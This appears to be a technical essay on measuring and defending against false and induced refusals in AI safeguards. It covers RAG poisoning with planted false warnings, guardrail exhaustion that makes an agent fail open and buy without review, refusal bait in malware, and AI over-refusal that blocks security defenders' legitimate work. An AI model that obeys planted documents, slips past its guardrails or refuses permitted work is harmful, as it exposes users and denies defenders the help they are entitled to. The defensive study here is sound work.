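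$$\mathrm{FPR}_{\text{worst}}(A) = \max_{a \in A}\ \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} \mathbb{1}\big[f(a(x)) = \text{block}\big].$$

An attacker's changes must leave each case harmless, or blocking it would not be an error. The attacker can always leave the cases unchanged, so the worst-case false-alarm rate can't be lower than the ordinary one. Nobody can try every attack, so a test only shows that the worst-case rate is at least as high as the rate under the strongest attack tried. A stronger attack may later raise the measured worst-case rate, even if the system hasn't changed.

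The result means little unless the test fixes five conditions:

- Access: what the attacker can read and change, including whether they know the safeguard's parameters.
- Budget: how many attempts or how much computing the attacker gets. In Anthropic's report on the prompt-injection benchmark, the success rate against Opus 5 rose from 0.4% with one attempt to 4.8% with 15.
- Share of users affected: whether the attack reaches one customer, everyone who shares a document collection, or all users.
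- Duration: how long the attack continues before someone stops it.
- Recovery time: how long the system takes to return to normal afterwards. Restoring a template may take minutes, whereas retraining a poisoned model takes much longer.

The last three conditions determine how much damage a given rate does. Let $\lambda$ be the number of harmless requests per day, $s$ the share affected, $w$ the false-positive rate among them during the attack and $r$ the ordinary rate. If the blocking continues at full strength until recovery, the number of extra wrongful blocks is

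$$\lambda\, s\,(w-r)\,(T_{\text{attack}} + T_{\text{recovery}}).$$

If the million requests in the example are one day's traffic, the attack causes 19,281 extra blocks a day. An attack stopped after 12 hours causes about 9,600 extra blocks, and one that lasts two weeks causes about 270,000.

In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, when the attacker gets $n$ attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. A test of refusals needs a slightly different rule, because one harmful answer may be all a criminal needs, while a user who is refused once can often try again. Researchers could give the attacker $n$ attempts to find the best attack, then measure how many new harmless tasks it blocks even after the user retries. They would also have to run the same tasks without the attack to see how many fail anyway.

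The worst-case rate should supplement the ordinary rate, since most systems aren't under attack most of the time. Suppose a change to the filter cuts wrongful blocks from 24,276 to 6,000 on each day of attack, but also reduces the number of harmful requests it catches from 950 to 900 every day, with or without an attack. If a miss costs 100 times as much as a wrongful block, the 50 extra misses cost 5,000 a day. The change saves 18,276 on each day of attack, so it lowers the total cost only if attacks take place on more than about 27% of days. A hospital that can't tolerate even one day of refusals might still want the change, but it would then be assigning refusals a cost higher than 1.

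### Groups and matched pairs

An average can hide unequal treatment even without an attack. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic as saying that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no switch to another model. A 5% switch rate could mean that every user was switched to another model in one session in 20, or that one user in 20 was switched in every session.

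Some evidence suggests that false refusals cluster. Campbell and colleagues looked at the ten prompts closest in meaning to each prompt in their cybersecurity data. Among the neighbours of refused prompts, 32.7% were also refused, compared with 12.3% among the neighbours of answered prompts. People whose work requires prompts like the refused ones will therefore be refused more often than average.

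Researchers already compare refusal rates for ethnic groups and political parties, but an attacker's victims may have nothing in common except a prompt template or a document collection. A report on false positives should therefore also group users by the components they share. OpenAI says it trained Astra so that it can refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. The report should count false positives separately for harmless users flagged by mistake, especially if someone could get them flagged on purpose.

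Dividing users into many groups makes it more likely that some will show a high false-positive rate by chance. If 200 groups each send 100 harmless requests and the true rate is 0.5% for all of them, about three groups will have a measured rate of 3% or more. An evaluator who finds a group with a high rate should test it again with new requests before calling it a victim. Zero refusals in 100 requests doesn't prove that a group is safe either, because that result is still compatible with a true rate of about 3%.

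Matched pairs help show what the system is reacting to. Each pair has a harmless case and a harmful case that differ, as far as possible, only in what makes one of them harmful. For example, a user might ask how to remove a program that restarts itself on their own computer in one case, and how to hide such a program on somebody else's in the other. A system gets credit for a pair only if it handles both cases correctly, so a system that blocks everything gets no credit, even though it is right on half of the individual cases.

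To test an attack, researchers can add the same planted text to a harmless case and a harmful one. The harmless case shows whether the text causes a wrongful block. The harmful case shows whether the system resists the attack only by letting through anything that contains the text, which would let attackers get harmful requests accepted by adding it.

Anthropic's harmless and harmful requests cover the same policy areas and languages, so they can be compared by subject, though pairing individual requests would be stricter. Even pairing has a limit, because a defender and an attacker may ask about malware in identical words, as Campbell and colleagues note. A system that sees only the text can't handle both requests correctly, so the test also has to specify what the system knows about the user.

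### Testing the whole system

The 0% refusal rate for Fable 5.1 through the API covers only the model. Users also have to get past Anthropic's classifiers, and Anthropic says in the same card that these will continue to block some harmless uses.

Evaluators faced the same problem with Fable 5. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that a flagged prompt never reached the model. In Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the coding tool Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log event. Through the API, the evaluator got a refusal and could either count the task as a failure, which measures what Fable can do, or retry with Opus 4.8, which is closer to what a customer gets.

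Safeguards can change a system's results substantially, so a test of the model alone would miss both the problems they cause and any later improvement. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) points out that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, although the two are the same model. paddo attributes the gap to cybersecurity safeguards, even though the affected tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity. In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz reports that classifiers were triggered on 42% of another benchmark, FrontierBench, before Opus 5 and on 5% with it.

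Testing the whole system also shows what happens after a false positive. In the second of Anthropic's two coding tests, the attacker succeeded in 56.87% of attempts on Fable 5.1. None of these successes came from the 2,826 requests that Fable answered itself. An older model took over the rest, about 64% of the requests, and the attacker succeeded on roughly 89% of those. An attacker might therefore be able to move a harmless task to a model that is easier to manipulate by getting the task flagged.

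That conclusion needs some caution because the requests that triggered the classifier may have contained more effective attacks to begin with, and the attacker in these tests may have trained against models more like the older one. On the other benchmark, the two models were about equally resistant, with attack success rates below 0.1% for both. Sending the same requests to each model would separate these explanations.

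Campbell and colleagues suggest measuring "operational impact", the effect on the user's task, as well as the refusal rate. For a security team, this could mean the share of infected computers it cleaned and how long that took. A system that refuses often but recovers quickly through a good fallback might score better than one that refuses rarely but leaves the task unfinished when it does. Measuring operational impact also reveals cases where the fallback answers but does the job badly, which a count of refusals would miss.

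### Who sets the costs

The developer usually decides how many false positives to accept. Anthropic says it chose "a wider safety margin" for Fable 5.1 because of the model's stronger hacking abilities. In *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Constantin (2026) reports that the company cut biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, but continued to bar dual-use work such as virology. An outsider can't tell from that percentage whether the classifier improved, Anthropic changed its view of how much harm each kind of error does, or both.

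There are good reasons to let developers decide. They see attacks across all their customers, and a customer who wants fewer refusals may ignore the risk to strangers. The people a weapon or hacking attack would harm usually have no say in the customer's settings.

The developer doesn't bear the harm of most wrongful blocks. If a refusal delays a hospital's response to an intrusion, patients and staff suffer, while the developer may lose only a few cents in fees. A developer that considers only its own losses will therefore set $C_{FP}$ too low, unless refusals drive away enough customers to matter.

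One compromise is to let customers choose how much weight each type of error gets, within limits set by the developer or a regulator. Anthropic already does something similar when it gives approved customers Mythos, which has looser safeguards. This works best when most of the harm from a mistake would fall on the customer who chose the weights. When the harm would fall on the public, someone accountable to the public should set the limits, though a regulator can be slow to correct a wrong limit.

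Whoever decides, a threshold reveals the costs behind it. If the operator blocks at a well-calibrated probability $t$, the implied ratio is

$$\frac{C_{FN}}{C_{FP}} = \frac{1-t}{t}.$$

Blocking at a 1% chance of harm treats a miss as 99 times as bad as a wrongful block, while blocking at 20% treats it as four times as bad. Publishing the ratio would let customers and regulators argue about it directly. It would probably give attackers little help, because they couldn't learn from the ratio alone which words raise a score.

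### A catastrophe with an unknown probability

The cost rule becomes unreliable when one kind of miss would be catastrophic. With the earlier figures of \$1 billion for a biological attack and \$10 for a false refusal, the threshold is about 1 in 100 million. Under this rule, a system should block a request with a 1 in 10 million chance of causing the attack and allow one with a 1 in a billion chance, but nobody can estimate such probabilities well enough to tell the two requests apart.

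One response is to set a fixed limit on misses in the catastrophic category and then choose the system with the fewest false positives among those that meet it:

$$\text{minimise } \mathrm{FPR} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{FNR} \le \alpha.$$

This avoids having to quantify the harm of a catastrophe or guess how likely any single request is to cause one. It suits cases where one miss could kill many people and a wrongful block mostly wastes time.

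Choosing the limit $\alpha$ still requires a judgement about how bad each kind of error is. If the limit is very strict, a system may have to wrongly block any number of requests to meet it. Test data may also be too limited to show that a system meets it. Fable 5.1's classifiers caught every harmful example in one of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, but that result doesn't rule out rare misses or failures against a new method of attack.

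When a system applies a strict rule to the gravest dangers, attackers also learn what to imitate. Tracebit's decoys, for example, imitated content about dangerous biology. The false positives may also be harmful. During an epidemic, an attacker who got vaccine researchers' requests blocked could add to the kind of harm the safeguard is meant to prevent.

A second limit, on the worst-case false-positive rate, would at least make this conflict visible. If no available system meets both limits, the operator could offer the riskiest functions only to verified users or keep people ready to take over blocked work. Allowing more misses might be reasonable for ordinary hacking but would be much harder to defend for biological weapons.

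### One score or two

A new model that makes fewer errors of both kinds, as OpenAI reports for Astra, is better however the two errors are weighted, at least on the requests in the test. An attacker could still cause it to make more errors of one kind than the old model.

Often, though, one error becomes less common while the other becomes more common. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that, on cybersecurity tasks in Claude Code, the model refuses malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refuses more harmless ones. Whether this is an improvement depends on how bad each error is and how common malicious requests are.

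The argument for a single score is that somebody has to choose a model and a threshold, and any choice implies a ratio between the costs of the two errors, even if nobody states it. A company that reports two separate error rates can also emphasise whichever looks better. Combining them into a total cost makes the other error harder to ignore and allows a direct comparison with having no safeguard at all.

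A single total can hide what went wrong, because very different failures can have the same total. If a missed harmful request counts 100 times as much as a false alarm, the attack in the traffic example adds about as much to the total as missing 193 more harmful requests. The attack calls for finding a tampered template, while the missed requests call for a better filter, and the two problems harm different people. A total also goes out of date whenever the base rate or the costs change.

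The safest approach is to publish the two errors separately, with and without an attack, and then calculate the total cost for a range of cost ratios. In the example of the changed filter, the change is worth making on a day of attack if a miss costs less than about 366 times as much as a wrongful block. People who put the ratio at 100 and 300 would therefore both make the change that day, while someone who puts it at 1,000 would keep the old filter.

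## Defences and what each one gives up

The changed filter in that example made fewer wrongful blocks but 50 more misses a day. Some defences against induced refusals and false alarms make the same trade-off. Others instead use more computing time, lose useful data or take up staff attention.

### Rejecting harmful training data

To protect the spam filter SpamBayes, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact, which measures what a new message would do to the filter before the filter learns from it:

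1. Draw 20 messages from the existing training pool, and another 50 for checking.
2. Train one filter on the 20 messages, and another on the same 20 plus the new one.
3. Compare how many of the 50 each filter gets wrong.
4. Do this for five separate samples, and reject the new message if it does significant harm on average.

With so few training messages, adding one can make a visible difference. In a test with 120 ordinary spam messages and seven versions of the dictionary attack, the defence caught every attack message and rejected no ordinary spam. Each attack message reduced the filter's correct decisions about legitimate mail by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam reduced them by at most 4.4. The test was small, so the true rate of wrongful rejection could still be about 2.5%. But a wrongful rejection does little damage, because the filter loses only one example of spam.

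The defence fails against the focused attack, which targets one expected message. The damage appears only when that message arrives, and the 50 messages used for checking may include nothing like it. Samples of past traffic failed to protect automatic signature generators for much the same reason. An organisation could add examples of mail it must not lose, such as last year's bids, but it would have to guess what an attacker might target.

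Retraining a small spam filter several times for each new message takes little compute, but doing the same for a large language model would take far too much. A team that fine-tunes one has to review the refusals in its data instead.

### Screening what the model reads

Training a model to separate its user's instructions from retrieved text works well against instructions planted in that text, but not against TabooRAG's false warnings. The training may also make a model ignore instructions it should follow, such as a safety procedure in a company manual.

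A system can also look for odd text by measuring perplexity, which for a text of $n$ tokens is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\Big).$$

If a language model gives every token in a text a probability of 1 in 20, the text's perplexity is 20. Gibberish scores much higher. Li and colleagues found that perplexity clearly separated the jamming and MutedRAG documents from genuine passages, but the scores of TabooRAG documents overlapped with those of genuine passages.

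They also tried six other defences with GPT-5.2 as the target. The percentages are the share of questions that TabooRAG still blocked.

| Defence | How it works | NQ | MS-MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 76.3% | 68.5% | 94.5% |
| Paraphrasing | GPT-5.2 rewords the question before the search | 74.1% | 43.8% | 95.4% |
| Injection filter | A classifier removes suspicious passages after the search | 76.9% | 71.2% | 83.1% |
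| Relevance check | GPT-5.2 scores each passage, and the system drops the least relevant | 71.3% | 66.7% | 78.5% |
| Second check of refusals | GPT-5.2 rejects a refusal that the passages don't support | 75.9% | 66.0% | 93.8% |
| Plausibility screening | A small model rejects new documents that seem fabricated | 75.0% | 64.7% | 92.3% |
| Fake-news screening | A classifier trained on news articles rejects suspicious new documents | 53.7% | 67.3% | 76.9% |

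Only five of the 18 results differ from the undefended rate by more than 10 points. Many of the others could be noise, since a single question shifts the rate by about 0.9 points on NQ and 1.5 on HotpotQA. No defence helped much on all three datasets.

A second check of refusals helps only modestly, because the checking model reads the same planted document and finds a plausible reason to refuse. Even these results may overstate the benefit, because the researchers counted a rejected refusal as a failed attack, although rejecting a refusal doesn't produce an answer.

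Relevance checks work poorly because the attacker writes each document to match the question. Plausibility screening did no better than chance. With its threshold set to pass about 95% of genuine passages, it also passed 96.3% of the planted documents.

The injection filter worked better when it screened only new uploads. On HotpotQA, this cut the attack's success rate to 76.0%, compared with 83.1% when the filter screened everything the search returned. Li and colleagues explain that filtering after the search can remove genuine passages and leave the planted one, so the model has less evidence against the false warning.

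The document screens can also reject far more genuine documents than planted ones, which the table doesn't show. Suppose a collection receives 10,000 uploads a day, 10 of them planted. A screen that passes 95% of genuine documents would reject about 500 genuine documents a day. If it also catches three in ten planted documents, roughly what the fake-news result on NQ suggests, it would stop three. The 500 could well include real product recalls and reports of real scandals, which resemble the planted documents that the screen is meant to catch.

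Paraphrasing doesn't reject any documents, but it adds a model call to every question and can change the question's meaning. Li and colleagues measured how often the attack succeeded under each defence, but not how many ordinary questions the defence spoiled. Their attacker also didn't adapt to the defences, so the defences may work less well in practice.

### Treating a refusal as an unfinished check

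ESET argues that no single language model should decide on its own that code is safe, and that missing output should trigger further checks. Those checks work best if they use a tool with different weaknesses. Alarming words in a comment may stop a language model, but they don't affect a program that runs the file in isolation and records the file's behaviour.

For a RAG system, switching to another language model is a weaker remedy. The overlap that Li and colleagues measured between nine models corresponds to an average correlation $\rho$ of about 0.28 between any two. If TabooRAG blocks a share $p$ of questions on every model, the chance that it also blocks a second model after blocking one is

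$$p + \rho\,(1-p).$$

At the average attack success rate of 66%, a question blocked on the first model would have about a 75% chance of being blocked on the second too. The second model would therefore answer about one blocked question in four, compared with one in three if the models failed independently.

After a refusal, the system could retry with different documents instead of a different model. If a question draws on five passages, the system can ask it five more times, leaving out a different passage each time. If it gets an answer only when one passage is missing, that passage probably caused the refusal, and the system can identify it to the user and the operator. This takes five more calls per refusal, which is practical while refusals are rare. An attacker could defeat it by planting two documents, because removing either one leaves the other in place.

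A genuine recall notice could produce the same pattern, so the system shouldn't delete the passage automatically. It could instead answer the safe part of the request. If a user asks about tea, it might list the brands that other documents support and say separately that one recent upload alleges contamination. The user gets an answer but also reads a false warning, so the attack still does some harm.

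Partial answers are risky when a request really is harmful, because someone can split a forbidden task into parts that each look innocent. The system therefore has to judge the parts together.

### Failing open or closed

Until another check finishes, the system must either block an action or let it through by default. If it lets actions through when time runs out, an attacker who exhausts the guardrail can bypass it rather than just stall the agent. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two defaults on ten online-shopping tasks, giving a guardrail 30 seconds to approve each of an agent's actions.

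| Condition | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No attack | 5 of 10 |
| Attack, system fails open | 6 of 10 |
| Attack, system fails closed | 3 of 10 |

When the system failed closed, it blocked 34 of 55 actions. When it failed open, the agent entered payment details and submitted a purchase that the guardrail hadn't reviewed. Ten tasks are too few to tell whether failing open improved on normal operation, and the agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Still, the purchase shows that an operator who keeps the service running risks letting the agent spend money without review.

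Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that the attacker wins under either default is too pessimistic if the operator can choose a default for each kind of action. When the guardrail stalls, a shopping agent could continue comparing prices but wait before paying. An attacker could still delay a purchase, but couldn't cause one without review. The designer has to sort the actions correctly, which is hard because some harmful actions look harmless. For example, an agent can leak private data by opening a web page if the address it requests contains that data.

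The right default also depends on how suspicious a missing answer is. CrowdStrike's *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities*, from October 2026, proposes treating a model's guardrails as a sign of security problems that defenders can act on. Refusal bait can be treated the same way, because an ordinary script has little reason to mention nuclear weapons.

Suppose a scanner reads 100,000 files, of which 100 are malicious. It refuses to analyse 20 of the malicious files and 100 of the clean ones. A refused file then has a 17% chance of being malicious, compared with 0.1% across all files. If a miss does 100 times as much harm as a wrongful block, the threshold for blocking is 1%. Since 17% is far above that, the scanner should hold the file.

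Bait can also get harmless files held, so the damage depends on how the system handles held files. Running them automatically in isolation limits the damage. Deleting them would let the attacker choose what the victim loses, and sending them all to human reviewers would create another queue to flood.

### Watching for attacks in operation

Bianco recommends monitoring refusal rates and using the results to plan for refusals. A targeted attack may not show up in the overall rate, so operators also need to break it down by user, source and topic. In a RAG system, they should record which documents the model had read before each refusal. If the model normally refuses one question in 200 but refused 31 of the 40 for which it had read a particular document, that document is worth inspecting.

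Monitoring doesn't prevent refusals by itself, but it can shorten an attack. It also creates a record of who asked about what, which may be sensitive in a hospital or law firm.

Sending a system test requests that are known to be harmless can reveal an attack before anyone complains. Cisco Talos advises security teams that are choosing a model to run a small set of representative cases several times, with the prompts and tools their analysts will use, and to track how often the model gives a usable answer. In its evaluation of 66 combinations of model and reasoning setting, more reasoning sometimes produced weaker or blocked responses. After choosing a model, a team could keep running the same cases to check for attacks.

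If an attack blocks a share $b$ of all questions, the chance that $m$ randomly chosen test questions reveal it is

$$1-(1-b)^m.$$

A test of 200 random questions has an 87% chance of detecting an attack that affects 1% of questions, but a 0.2% chance of detecting one that affects one question in 100,000. Like the spam-filter defence, random testing therefore catches broad damage but misses narrowly targeted attacks.

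Limiting how many alarms one source can raise keeps reviewers from being overwhelmed. If each account can file only five reports a day, an attacker needs 60 accounts to file 300 a day. That would stop a lone attacker but not a network of accounts as large as the one Meta removed in Indonesia. On a computer network, a hard limit could help an intruder, who could use up a machine's quota with trivial alerts before starting the real attack. Grouping the excess alarms is safer than discarding them, although someone still has to look at the groups.

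Appeals can correct errors that automated checks miss if the victim knows about the block and can wait. They suit a suspended account better than a malware scan. People whose content broke the rules can appeal too, so a generous process takes up reviewers' time and sometimes restores harmful material. If an operator deliberately makes a system too cautious, for example by faking uncertainty in lending decisions, an outsider needs evidence the operator can't manipulate, such as a proof of calibration.

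### Vetted access for defenders

*AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell et al., 2026) reports that explaining a legitimate purpose in the prompt didn't reliably prevent refusals by the 2024 models it studied. Describing damage already under way seemed to help a little, but an attacker could easily copy such descriptions.

Campbell recommends treating authorisation as "a first-class system signal, not just text in a prompt". A provider would verify a customer and attach the permission to the account, where the wording of a request can't change it. The safeguard would then have information that it can't get from the text.

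The account then becomes a more valuable target. Kelly says on the blog of the software vendor Waxell that organisations need to know which models their agents can reach and with which credentials. Kelly also reports that OpenAI advises customers of its Daybreak security programme to isolate such work from production systems and the open internet, monitor the agents, and review tool calls before they run. These precautions limit the damage if someone takes over an agent that refuses less, but they slow the work down.

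Vetted access can disappear when a team needs it. According to the design company ZURB, OpenAI withdrew cybersecurity researchers' access without notice, called this a technical error and told them to verify themselves again. Losing access in the middle of an intrusion would do the same harm as a refusal.

Bianco therefore wants security teams to have a fallback model or one that doesn't refuse their work. Cisco Talos argues that these teams should set their own safeguards and be able to suspend particular ones when authorised. This gives a team more control in an emergency, but it also makes the team responsible for securing the system. An intruder or dishonest employee who gains control of the system will face fewer refusals.

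### Does preventing refusals make misuse easier?

The main objection to making refusals harder to trigger is that it also helps people with harmful requests. This is true of any defence that only raises the threshold for blocking.

A second defence that Nelson and colleagues tested on SpamBayes adjusted the filter's thresholds, because the dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail. They trained the filter on half of the training data, scored the other half and chose new thresholds from those scores. Under attack, the filter no longer labelled any legitimate mail as spam, though it marked a moderate amount as unsure. But it also labelled almost all spam as unsure, even when the attack made up only 1% of the messages. Users would have got their legitimate mail back but lost most of the filter's benefit.

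Other repairs have had similar side effects. Microsoft's exemption for certain database files let a known malicious script go undetected, and retraining models to remove refusal backdoors made them answer harmful requests more often.

A defence can avoid this trade-off by removing the attacker's influence or giving the system better information. Rejecting a poisoned message leaves the filter's thresholds unchanged. A second scanner can catch malware that a refusal would have hidden, so it may also reduce misses. Vetted access only partly avoids the trade-off, because verification adds information but the customer also gets looser safeguards. There is less evidence that defences can avoid the trade-off than that it exists. Nelson and colleagues showed that their first defence recognised attack messages, but they didn't measure how much spam the protected filter then caught.

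Teaching a model to disregard alarming words in files would help a malware scanner, but somebody could then get a harmful request past the safeguard by putting it in a file and asking the model to carry it out. The safeguard therefore has to judge what the model is about to write or do, as well as what it has read.

An operator could restrict a malware scanner's reply to "malicious", "clean" or "unsure". Those replies can't contain instructions for building a weapon, so relaxing the model's refusals for this task should add little risk of misuse. The analyst would lose the explanation of the verdict, and a company using a hosted model would need the provider to allow the change. An assistant that writes free text still needs a check on its answers, and an attacker may be able to trigger that check too.
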